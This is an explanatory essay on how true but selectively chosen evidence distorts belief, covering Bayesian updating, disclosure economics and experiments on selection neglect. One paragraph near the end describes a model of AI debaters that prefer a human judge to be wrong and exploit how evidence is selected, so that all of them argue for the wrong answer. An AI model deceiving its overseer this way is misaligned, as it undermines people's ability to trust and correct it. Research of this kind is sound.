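# How selected and unrepresentative evidence makes beliefs strong and can reverse them

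## What makes a body of true evidence unrepresentative?

Selected evidence is true information that reached a person partly because of what it shows. Most of what people know about the world beyond their own lives arrives this way. Reporters pick the events worth a story, scientists decide which results to write up, and friends forward the articles that struck them. A person can check every item, find no error, and still form a false belief, because the missing items would have changed it. Statisticians call this selection bias. Philosophers ask how a reasonable person should respond to selected facts, while economists and psychologists study whether real people respond that way, and why a public with plenty of accurate information can still become divided or reverse its opinion.

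### A large group supplies any number of examples

In *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander deliberately builds a false picture of cardiologists. He begins with news reports about some thirty of them. One in Maryland performed more than 500 unnecessary operations for money, eleven in Kentucky did much the same, and one on Long Island was accused of hiring someone to kill a rival. By the end of the list, a reader is ready to believe that something is wrong with the profession. Alexander then admits that he chose cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they behave worse than anyone else.

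Alexander took the idea from the writer Alyssa Vance, who coined the term "Chinese robber fallacy" to describe blaming one group for a problem that every group has. He adds that China has more than a billion people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer has a million true cases to draw on. Reading them out at one every ten seconds, twelve hours a day, would take about 231 days (Alexander's figure of four months is too low). Afterwards, the listener would still not know whether Chinese people rob more than others do. The usual warning against stereotypes, that people shouldn't generalise from a single example, doesn't help here.

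To work out a rate from a set of stories, the listener needs to know the size of the group they come from. Alexander uses police brutality as an example. Suppose someone recalls one horrifying story a week and guesses that fifty more go unreported for each. That makes about 2,650 incidents a year. If the country has 100,000 police officers, there is one incident a year for every 38 officers, and if it has a million, one for every 377. Many people with firm views on police brutality could not say which number of officers is closer to the truth.

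True reports can also mislead about trends. In a 2015 poll that Alexander cites, 58% of likely American voters agreed that there was a "war on police". Yet 2015 was on course to be the safest year for police since 1887, except for 2013, as measured by officers shot dead by attackers. Gun deaths are only one measure of danger, but a country that size will always have enough of them to supply stories about a war on police.

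### What a list of true cases is worth

We can use probability to calculate how such a list should affect belief. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, from 0 to 1. One common reading, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, treats credence as a fair betting ratio, so with a credence of 0.1, ten cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9, and odds of 8 to 1 are a credence of about 0.89. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The updated odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

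Suppose an invented profession has 50,000 members, and a newcomer has a credence of 0.1 in the claim that they are five times as prone to scandal as other professionals. Each member has a 5 in 1,000 chance of a scandal on their record if the claim is true, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is false. A lottery picks one member, who turns out to have a scandal on their record. This result is five times as probable if the claim is true, so the newcomer's odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a credence of about 0.36. If the lottery instead picks a thousand members and five have scandals, the likelihood ratio is about 58 and the newcomer's credence rises to about 0.87.

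A list of thirty scandals from a writer who went looking for thirty would leave the newcomer's credence at 0.1, even though five cases drawn by lottery nearly settled the question. The profession contains around 50 scandals if the claim is false and around 250 if it is true, so the writer can fill the list either way, and the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

The size of the profession matters just as much. If it had only 5,000 members, the ordinary rate would produce about five scandals in total. The same true list of thirty would then be strong evidence, even from the same hostile writer, because it would be almost impossible unless the claim, or something like it, were correct.

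### Samples and the rules that produce them

A sample is the part of a larger set of items that a person has. It is representative if its make-up does not differ systematically from that of the whole set. A selection rule determines which items reach the person. For example, one rule might pick members of a group by lottery, while another picks only members with a scandal. Selection neglect is the mistake of treating a sample picked by the scandal rule as though it had been picked by lottery.

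Selection differs from random error because it is systematic. A random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, but its typical error shrinks tenfold when the sample grows a hundredfold. Selection error doesn't shrink this way. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but a pollster's address list is half as likely to include a supporter as an opponent. As the poll grows, its result settles on 38%, even though the list excludes neither group entirely. As Bostrom (2014) points out in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine-tuning*, sampling some parts of a population more thinly than others is enough to create the effect.

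*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a similar case from the American presidential election of 1936. The magazine *Literary Digest* polled a vast number of people and forecast a large win for the Republican, Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations, and in the Depression many of the poor, who favoured Roosevelt, had neither a phone nor a car. Uneven reply rates made the skew worse. George Gallup called the election correctly with a sample a thousandth of the size. He also forecast the magazine's mistaken figure to within 1%, which shows that someone who understands how a sample was selected can predict its skew.

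### Reasoning from everything one knows

An older philosophical principle covers these cases. It holds that a person should reason from all their evidence, which includes how they learned each fact. Rudolf Carnap gave the principle its best-known form in 1950 as the requirement of total evidence. He held that logic determines the probability of a hypothesis given a body of evidence, much as it determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises. "The profession is scandal-prone" therefore has one correct probability given thirty scandals, and another given thirty scandals and the knowledge that a writer hunted for them. Because logic doesn't determine which of these probabilities a person should bet by, Carnap's requirement is needed to settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that he placed the requirement in the methodology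 of induction, as a rule that a person should bet by the probability given all the relevant evidence available at the time.

The principle also helps avoid confusing two kinds of support. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes a claim's overall support, its probability on the total evidence, from incremental support, a rise in its probability. In the lottery example, the single scandal gave incremental support to the claim about the newcomer, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.36, but the claim was still more likely false than true.

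In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Patrick Suppes objected to the requirement of total evidence on the grounds that working scientists often set aside part of their data because using all of it is too unwieldy, and that deductive logic has no such rule. But the comparison with deduction seems to support the requirement. Adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid, whereas one more fact can overturn a probable conclusion, so leaving a fact out can matter a great deal. The complaint about unwieldiness is fair, since nobody can reason from everything. A usable version of the requirement would be to include any evidence that would change the conclusion, which often includes the rule by which the evidence was selected.

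The standard image comes from a 1939 book by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in a passage reproduced by MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive. A scientist studying sea life casts a net, examines the catch, and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller ones, which the net cannot hold. The scientist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish."

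Eddington used the net to stand for the human senses and intellect, which he believed were the source of the basic laws of physics. C. D. Broad drew a more general moral in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*. Anyone who had noticed the size of the mesh could have worked out the law about length without fishing, and would have begun it with "No fish that I can catch". Bostrom's version in the *Primer* compares two nets. One lets small fish through, so a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is no evidence about how many small fish there are. The other samples the whole pond at random, so the same catch would be good evidence that there are few small fish.

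The scientist's claim about gills is better supported than the claim about length. The mesh sorts by size, not by gills, so the catch is reasonable evidence about gills in creatures large enough to be caught, but not in smaller ones. A selection rule distorts the evidence on questions it is connected to, so the same facts can be a sound basis for one conclusion and worthless for another.

### Where the selecting happens

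Facts can drop out at three stages before a person learns them: when people produce or publish them, when others pass them on, and when the person seeks or notices them.

In Francis Bacon's example from 1620, which Bostrom quotes, the selection happens when the evidence is produced. Someone shows a man a temple picture of people who made vows to the gods and then survived shipwreck, and the man asks where the painter has put those who made vows and drowned. Records of share prices can be selective in a similar way. The best long records come from the American and British exchanges, which had a century of stable politics and growth behind them, while wars and revolutions wiped out some exchanges elsewhere. An investor who studies only the surviving records will probably overrate shares. Definitions can also exclude cases. *Categorizing Selection Effects*, a forum post, notes that the main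 American unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out those who have given up hope of finding any. In science, journals print striking results more readily than dull ones.

Editors, friends and the software that ranks posts rarely pass on reports of ordinary events. A police officer's uneventful shift doesn't make headlines, and few people forward an article about a cardiologist who treated patients competently all day.

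People can make their own evidence unrepresentative through what they seek and notice. Bacon also complained that people notice the omens that come true and overlook the far more numerous ones that fail. A search engine makes it easy to do this by accident. According to a piece that Alexander cites, a Google News search for "war on cops" in 2015 returned 32,000 results, all selected because they contained the phrase.

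Mild preferences at each stage compound quickly. Suppose that half the findings on some question are favourable to a claim and half are unfavourable, and that a favourable one is twice as likely to be published, twice as likely to be shared once published, and twice as likely to be noticed by the reader. The reader then sees eight favourable findings for every unfavourable one, even though each person along the way had only a modest leaning and most would sincerely deny having slanted anything. Sandberg notes in *Observer selection effects* that selection bias can be deliberate, as when a researcher cherry-picks data, or accidental.

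Where the evidence was lost also determines who shares the skew. A result that was never published is missing for everyone, including the most diligent reader. A story that one circle of friends does not pass around is missing for that circle, but its members could find it elsewhere if they knew to look. Evidence that one person overlooks may be obvious to a colleague.

### Selection without lying

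Alexander returns to this distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, arguing that news outlets, from the *New York Times* to the conspiracy site Infowars, seldom invent facts and mostly mislead by choosing among true ones. One of his hardest cases is the Infowars story that nobody died in the shooting at Sandy Hook school. Its author relied on a real FBI report that listed no murders in the town that year. The report listed none because the FBI compiled its figures from local police reports, and the state police had handled the investigation.

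Alexander's readers objected, citing a $965 million defamation verdict over the claim that the bereaved parents were actors. His thesis depends on a narrow idea of lying, in which an outlet that accurately reports someone else's false claim has told the truth. That is too generous here, because the claim that the parents were actors is still false, and a reader could reject it by checking it. Checking does much less against a statement like "The FBI listed no murders," which is true but misleads by omission.

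There is some evidence that vaccine-sceptical Facebook posts that fact-checkers had not flagged did more harm than posts about COVID-19 vaccines that they had flagged as false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that the flagged posts lowered the average American Facebook user's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05%, while the unflagged ones lowered it by 2.3%, or 46 times as much (Your Local Epidemiologist, *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?*). According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the unflagged content was less persuasive, but far more people saw it. The most viewed link, with 55 million views, was a true report that a doctor had died of a rare clotting disorder shortly after a first dose.

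These are estimates of what people intended to do, not of what they did, and an unflagged post can be inaccurate. Still, the doctor's story has the same structure as the cardiologists'. If nine people in a thousand die each year, about 35,000 of any 100 million people will die in a given fortnight, whether or not they have just been vaccinated. Some vaccines do cause rare deaths, and the doctor's death may have been one of them, but a single story is not enough to work out how rare such deaths are.

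The effect of selection over time depends on whether the selection rule stays the same. If the evidence reaching someone shifts from favouring one side to favouring the other, the result may be a belief swing, in which they go from being confident in one position to being confident in its opposite. If evidence keeps reaching them because it fits what they already think, the result is entrenchment, in which they grow more confident even though the evidence was always going to agree with them.

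## How should you update on facts that someone else has chosen?

The newcomer learned nothing from the hostile writer's thirty scandals, but most chosen facts are more informative than that. The listener has to work out how much each one should change their beliefs.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but allows omissions. The buyer can't look at the box. The arguer points out that it has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones. Each true sign like this seems to be a reason for the buyer to raise their credence that the box holds a diamond. But if the buyer did so every time, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make them believe anything.

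The buyer can avoid this mistake by following Carnap's requirement of total evidence, which Yudkowsky takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The buyer's evidence includes the fact that someone with a reason to sell the box chose to mention the stamp. The buyer should estimate how often an arguer like this one would make this speech about a box with a diamond, and how often about an empty box.

### The same three heads

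Yudkowsky's simplest case is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with each equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How probable is it that the coin favours heads?

Suppose the speaker chose those three positions before flipping the coin and would have reported them whatever the results. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favours heads, so three heads multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The listener's odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a credence of about 0.89, the same as if they had watched those three flips.

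Now suppose the speaker's rule is to report every head and nothing else. The listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so the seven tails divide them by 128, giving final odds of 8 to 128, or 1 to 16, and a credence of about 0.06. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, compares these two results to show that a listener who knows the speaker's rule will update correctly, but one who mistakes the second rule for the first will have a credence of 0.89 when it should be 0.06, even though everything the speaker said was true.

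A speaker who wants the coin to look as if it favours heads, and has time to mention only three flips, might instead follow the rule of naming three heads at random and staying quiet if there are fewer than three. The listener then learns nothing from the positions of the named flips, because every set of three is equally likely to be named, whichever coin it is. They learn only that there were at least three heads, which has a probability of 0.997 if the coin favours heads and 0.701 if it favours tails. The likelihood ratio is 1.42, so the listener's credence that the coin favours heads rises only from 0.5 to 0.59.

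Even a small change to this rule affects what the listener should believe. If the speaker names the earliest three heads instead of a random three, the listener can infer that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were all tails. Three heads and six tails give odds of 1 to 8, or a credence of 0.11.

Listeners are often unsure which rule the speaker is following, and they can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose a listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to have picked three positions at random before the flips or to be naming every head. After the report, the first rule is slightly more probable than the second (0.55 against 0.45), because the report was a little more likely under it. The listener's credence that the coin favours heads is then the weighted average of 0.89 (under the first rule) and 0.06 (under the second), which is 0.51. The report barely changes the listener's belief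 about the coin, even though it would be strong evidence for heads if they knew the speaker was following the first rule, and strong evidence against if they knew it was the second.

The more flips there are, the more easily a speaker can mislead by choosing which ones to report. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will still produce about a hundred tails, and a speaker who reports only those can persuade a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails.

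The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host opens door 2, and the room behind it is empty. Whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on how the host decides which door to open. In the standard version, he always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random when there are two. He then opens door 2 half the time when the money is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 3, so door 3 is twice as likely to hide the money and the contestant should switch. If he opens door 2 every night whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely. If he opens a door only for contestants who have already picked the money, switching always loses. Yudkowsky thinks that people get the standard version wrong because they update on the empty room and forget that the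 host chose to open it.

### What a listener can learn from silence

The speaker who names three random heads has to stay quiet when ten flips produce fewer than three. The probability of this is 0.003 if the coin favours heads and 0.299 if it favours tails, so a listener who knows the rule and hears nothing should lower their credence that the coin favours heads to about 0.01. Before the flips, the listener has an 85% chance of ending up at 0.59 and a 15% chance of ending up at 0.01, which averages to their starting credence of 0.5. Under any rule that the listener knows, the speaker can move the listener's credence on a particular occasion but can't expect to move it in a chosen direction on average.

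Economists extended this reasoning and found conditions under which silence reveals everything the silent person knows. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can label the box with the exact number, a vaguer statement, or nothing, but can't lie.

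Suppose every number of apples is equally common and buyers start by treating an unlabelled box as average, so they pay for 50 apples. Sellers with 51 or more would do better to label their boxes. Once they do, unlabelled boxes hold between zero and 50 apples, and buyers who notice will pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 or more then gain by labelling too, and the average falls to 12.5. It keeps falling, to 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, until only sellers with empty boxes have nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman's buyers don't need to go through these rounds or have any experience of the seller, because they can work out the end point by thinking about who would leave a box unlabelled.

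Buyers read vague labels the same way. "At least six apples" is true of a box of sixty, but a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. So buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. In Grossman's model, governments that outlaw lying don't also need laws that force sellers to disclose information, even when there is only one seller.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data on his product and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is as bad for the product as it could be. The salesman then can't do better than to reveal everything.

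Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the results. The salesman then shows the best ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. How impressed the buyer should be depends on how many results the salesman had to choose from. If test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the third-best of ten scores averages about 73, while the third-best of a thousand averages 99.7. Three scores above 95 would therefore be remarkable if the salesman had ten to choose from, but routine if he had a thousand.

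The unravelling argument requires that sellers can't lie, that buyers can check claims for free and are shrewd enough to follow the reasoning, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that this last condition is strong in his model, where the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which real buyers can rarely do. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a furnace salesman brings a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. The buyer can check the chart, but will find it much harder to discover how many other charts the salesman might have brought.

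Unravelling stops partway when buyers don't know how much the seller holds. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, traces this finding to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). Suppose half of all sellers have a test score for their product, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, while the other half never ran a test and their products average 50. Buyers can't tell which sellers have scores, so they shouldn't assume the worst about a silent seller, who might be hiding a terrible result or might have nothing to show. Sellers with scores above about 41 disclose them, sellers with lower scores stay silent, and buyers value a silent seller's product at about 41, the true average of all the silent ones. A seller with a score of 20 is better off staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from the untested sellers.

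The cut-off falls as buyers become surer that the seller has a score. It is 24 if 90% of sellers have one, and 9 if 99% do. So a listener should be more suspicious of an omission when the speaker is more likely to have had something to omit. A drug company that doesn't mention side effects has almost certainly looked for them, but a neighbour who recommends a plumber without mentioning prices may not remember them.

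Gao's own model covers senders with large sets of data, such as companies that submit trial results to a regulator. It is easier to check that the submitted data are real than that they are complete, and Gao finds that the sender's best strategy is to drop observations until the rest look like the complete data they would have if the truth were more favourable. For example, thirty flips of a coin that favours tails typically give ten heads and twenty tails. If the sender drops fifteen of the tails, the remaining ten heads and five tails look just like fifteen honest flips of a coin that favours heads. Readers therefore become sceptical of people who really did flip a coin that favours heads fifteen times and report every flip. In Gao's model, senders with a lot of data and bad news gain, while those with good news or little data lose, because they disclose everything and still don't get full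 credit. When the reader knows how much data each sender has, dropping observations no longer works and senders disclose everything.

### Choosing what to investigate

A speaker can persuade without hiding anything if they choose what gets investigated. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge thinks wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, so she convicts when her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. She and the prosecutor both start with a credence of 0.3. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of his investigation, but he decides which forensic tests to run and which questions to ask the witnesses.

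If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs an investigation that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30% of the time. His best option is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant but also incriminates an innocent one with a probability of 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. Half of the defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, so when the judge sees one, her credence in guilt is 0.5 and she convicts. As a result, she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

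The judge has made no error of reasoning. Her credence is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, so it averages 0.3, which is the true rate of guilt. When her credence is 0.5, the defendant is guilty half the time. She is also no worse off than if there had been no investigation. She would then have acquitted everyone and got 70 of 100 verdicts right, and under the prosecutor's scheme she also gets 70 right (the 40 acquittals and 30 of the 60 convictions). But a full investigation would have let her get all 100 right, and the prosecutor would have won only 30 convictions instead of 60.

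By contrast, a judge who doesn't know how the prosecutor designed his investigation and takes every result as proof has an average credence in guilt of 0.6, twice the true rate. The prosecutor could also get more convictions from her, because she would convict all 100 defendants if his investigation incriminated all of them. The judge who understood the scheme would ignore that investigation and acquit everyone.

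Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that letting the prosecutor hide inconvenient results doesn't change the outcome, as long as the judge knows which investigation he carried out and he can't forge a result. She can treat a missing result as a bad one. Real investigations aren't designed as precisely as the one in the example, but rougher versions seem common enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that tobacco companies commission outside studies on the health effects of smoking and can limit how precise those studies will be. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to hand over important evidence that favours the accused, but it can't make them hand over results of tests they decided not to run.

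Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor more convictions, as long as the judge reasons correctly and knows the prosecutor's rule. There is no comparable limit for listeners who have the rule wrong, like Davis's trusting listener with the ten thousand flips. So it matters which kind of listener people usually are, which experiments on selection neglect test.

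### What an advocate's case is worth

Yudkowsky warns against ignoring advocates altogether, because people can dismiss anything they would rather not hear by objecting that the argument was filtered. An advocate's case is usually weaker evidence than the same facts from a neutral source, but it is still evidence, and it can count against the advocate's conclusion.

Suppose the box in the earlier example could have ten signs of a diamond. Each has a probability of 2/3 if there is a diamond and 1/3 if there isn't, and the arguer mentions every sign that the box has. The arithmetic is the same as for the speaker who reports every head. If the arguer names six signs, the other four are missing, and the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a diamond, a credence of 0.8. Five signs leave the buyer at 0.5. Four signs give odds of 1 to 4, so the buyer's credence should fall to 0.2 even though all four points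 are true and favour a diamond, because a box with a diamond would probably have more signs.

The right update depends on whether the arguer has finished. Suppose the arguer goes through the signs in no particular order and a phone call interrupts after the third. The buyer knows only that there are at least three signs, so their credence should be 0.59, as it was after three random heads. If the arguer names three signs and says "that's everything", the buyer's credence should be 0.06.

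The buyer can do this only if they have some idea of what a good case would look like. Four signs out of a possible ten make a poor case, but four out of five make an excellent one. The buyer also needs some sense of how good the arguer is, because a lazy one may miss signs that a better one would have found. Yudkowsky jokes that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. The reasoning is sound if the listener hears roughly the best that creationists can do, but five minutes with someone who has never thought about the subject would show very little.

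People are most tempted to dismiss an argument as one-sided when it annoys them, but Yudkowsky thinks this is often when they are least justified in doing so. Someone who gets angry at an opposing article usually knows the subject and has already taken their own side's best points into account, so it matters little if the article omits them. If the article contains a fact that is new to them, they should give it nearly its full weight. People who are new to a subject and have heard only one side need to be the most careful.

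### Two advocates

Courts deal with one-sided speakers by hearing one from each side. Any piece of evidence helps either the prosecution or the defence, so in theory someone has a motive to present it and the court will hear everything. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, but much less well when a question has many sides.

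Hearing from two opposing speakers can work even for a naive listener. If one speaker names every head in the ten flips and the other names every tail, the listener hears of three heads and seven tails and arrives at the correct probability, 0.06, without considering anyone's motives. But this works because both speakers have time to finish. If each can name only three flips, the listener will usually hear of three heads and three tails and stay at 0.5. A listener who understands both speakers' rules can't do any better in that case, because the two coins are equally likely to produce at least three heads and three tails (the probability is 0.70 for each), so the reports don't help tell the coins apart.

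Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is shrewd and knows what the relevant questions are and what each party wants, because even a single party will then disclose everything if the decision-maker is suspicious of anything left out. If the decision-maker isn't shrewd or is poorly informed, competition generally isn't sufficient, though it can make up for those weaknesses when the parties' interests are opposed enough or when the decision-maker is trying to serve the parties' own welfare.

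The condition about opposed interests is easy to overlook. Two car makers will readily expose faults in each other's cars, but both will keep quiet about a fault that all cars share. They could debate fiercely and still leave out the most important thing a buyer should know.

In theory, the number of debaters can matter too. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models AI systems that know the answer to a question and compete for the approval of a human judge, who adds up the evidence but doesn't account for how the debaters selected it. If the truth is slightly easier to argue for and the systems slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, an even number of debaters will all give the right answer and an odd number will all give the wrong one. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the systems slightly prefer the judge to be right.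 The result assumes that the debaters plan perfectly and that there are only two possible answers.

### When the calculation is out of reach

The examples so far have involved a handful of selection rules, but a thorough listener would have to consider every rule the speaker might be following. Ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways, and for each outcome a truthful speaker could report any of 1,024 subsets of the flips. A rule assigns one of those subsets to each outcome, so there are 1,024¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 3,083 digits. Nobody can consider them all, so listeners have to make do with a few plausible ones.

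Abram Demski's essay *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), collected in LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, also describes a deeper problem that no amount of computing power would solve. Demski imagines a listener who hears a stream of statements from an honest speaker. The listener wants to reason about both the statements and how the speaker chooses them, and to be able to learn any rule that a computer program could follow.

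Suppose the speaker is listing every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A program could produce that list, so this is one of the rules the listener can learn. After enough statements, the listener's credence in this rule rises above 0.5. The listener must then think it more likely than not that the speaker will eventually state any given theorem, even one that nobody has mentioned yet. Since an honest speaker states only truths, the listener's credence in every theorem must already be above 0.5, and their credence in every statement that the axioms refute must be below 0.5.

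The listener could then tell whether a provable-or-refutable statement was provable by checking whether their credence in it was above 0.5. But logicians have proved that no program can sort all the provable statements of arithmetic from all the refutable ones. So a listener who computes their credences with a program, as any computer does and as people presumably do, can't have all the properties that Demski asked for. They have to give up complete trust in the speaker, the ability to learn every possible rule, or perfectly consistent credences.

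This probably shouldn't worry an ordinary listener much. The proof needs an endless supply of statements whose logical connections the listener can't fully work out, and most of the difficulty comes from arithmetic, not from selection. It doesn't apply to ten flips of a coin. But it does mean that a reasoner can't follow the rule "take account of how the speaker chose the facts" exactly in every case. People who reason well about selected evidence are using a simplified picture of the speaker, which can be wrong.

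Speakers can make the listener's job much easier by saying how they chose which facts to report. Davis is mainly concerned with people who leave out facts because their community would punish them for reporting those facts, and recommends that they at least tell listeners they are leaving things out. If a speaker announces "I'm only going to mention the heads", the listener can work out that the flips left out were tails, even though the speaker has left out just as much as one who keeps the rule secret.

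## Do people allow for what they are not shown?

The buyers in Grossman's model infer from a missing label that a box of apples is empty. Psychologists and economists have tested whether real people reason this way. In most of the experiments, they show people part of the evidence, explain how the rest went missing, and pay for accurate answers.

### Four numbers out of six

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) describes one of the most detailed of these experiments, which he ran at the University of Bonn. A computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the participant has to estimate their average. The participant sees one number and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. A computerised source then shows every number on the same side of 100 as the guess, much as a news outlet might cater for its audience. If there are fewer than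 three of those, it adds randomly chosen numbers from the other side until it has shown three. Participants knew this rule and couldn't start until they had answered questions about it correctly.

Any number the source holds back must therefore be on the opposite side of 100 from the guess. Someone who guessed "above" knows that each missing number is 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate for it is 70. For someone who guessed "below", the best estimate is 130.

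In the second of the eight tasks, the first number was 150, which suggests guessing "above". The source then showed 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, and counting each as 70 gives an average of 110 for all six numbers. Someone who forgets the missing numbers will average the four visible ones and answer 130.

Enke compared 74 people who did these tasks with a control group of 38. The control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, so they had the same information, but all of it was on the screen. Their median answer was 110, the true average. The median answer in the group with selected numbers was 120, which earned nothing, because people could earn at most €18 minus a fifth of their squared error.

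The gap between the groups was largest in this task. The selected group's average answer leaned towards the visible numbers in all eight tasks, but its median answer was correct in three of them. To combine the tasks, Enke scored each answer on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers, so an answer of 120 in the second task scores 0.5. The selected group scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Its answers were worth €6.33 on average, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

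Few people consistently corrected halfway, although a score of 0.5 might suggest that the typical person does. Enke looked for the method that best fitted each person's answers, in this group and in two others that did almost the same tasks. For 60% of people, the best fit was either the correct method or the plain average of the visible numbers. Only 53% of people used one method for at least three of their eight answers, and 87% of those were at one of these two extremes. The other 47% were erratic but still leaned towards what they could see, with an average score of 0.35. So the evidence for two distinct types of people comes from about half of the participants.

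Practice didn't help. Another 75 people did six extra tasks first, and after each one they learned the true average and what their answer would have earned. They still neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else. This may be because the feedback showed how far off they were but not why, and a single miss could have been bad luck.

### Forgetting the gap or failing to fill it

Enke argues that people ignore missing numbers mainly because they never think of them, rather than because they think of them but can't work out what to do. Most people seem to have been able to do the arithmetic, since almost 80% of those he asked could correctly estimate the average of ten numbers that were all above 100.

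He then removed the selection and showed participants four of eight numbers, chosen at random. The numbers average 100 in the long run, so 100 is the best estimate for each missing one. If the four visible numbers average 130, the best estimate for the average of all eight is 115. Anyone whose only difficulty was with the selection rule should have done well here, but people averaged the visible numbers about as often as before. This suggests that most of the people who went wrong in the main experiment had ignored the missing numbers entirely, rather than assuming they were typical.

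Enke also varied how hard the visible numbers were to handle. In a simple version, every number was 70 or 130. In a complex version, the low numbers were still 70, but the high ones were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. After a guess of "above", the missing numbers were all 70s in both versions, so they were equally easy to allow for. But the visible numbers might be 130 four times in the simple version and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the complex one. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in the simple version, where the median participant made no error. Reducing the number of draws from six to two had a similar effect. People seem to have less attention left for missing numbers when they have more to do with the visible ones.

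Finally, Enke used a one-line hint to tell participants to also pay attention to the balls the source had not shown them. The hint contained no new information, but it cut the average score from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. Some neglect remained, so he accepts that a few people probably did struggle to work out the correction.

### Knowing the rule, or only that there is one

Enke's participants knew exactly how the source chose what to show, but López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about this. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with each number equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball, but each blue ball only one time in ten. The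 student then guessed how many red balls were in the urn and said how confident they were.

Suppose the urn has 40 red balls. In fifty draws, the computer will typically draw 20 red balls and 30 blue ones, and show all 20 of the red but only three of the blue. A student who knows the rule can count the 27 missing balls as blue and correctly guess 40. A student who considers only the balls shown will see that 87% are red and guess 60, the highest number available.

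Of the 62 students who knew the rule, very few seem to have been misled in this way. They guessed 60 in 31% of rounds, close to the one-third of urns that had 60 red balls. Only 57% of their guesses were the best available, but their mistakes didn't favour red. Another 62 students knew they were seeing only some of the five balls, but not how the computer chose them. They guessed 60 in 53% of rounds. A final group, who didn't know that any balls were missing, guessed 60 in 57%.

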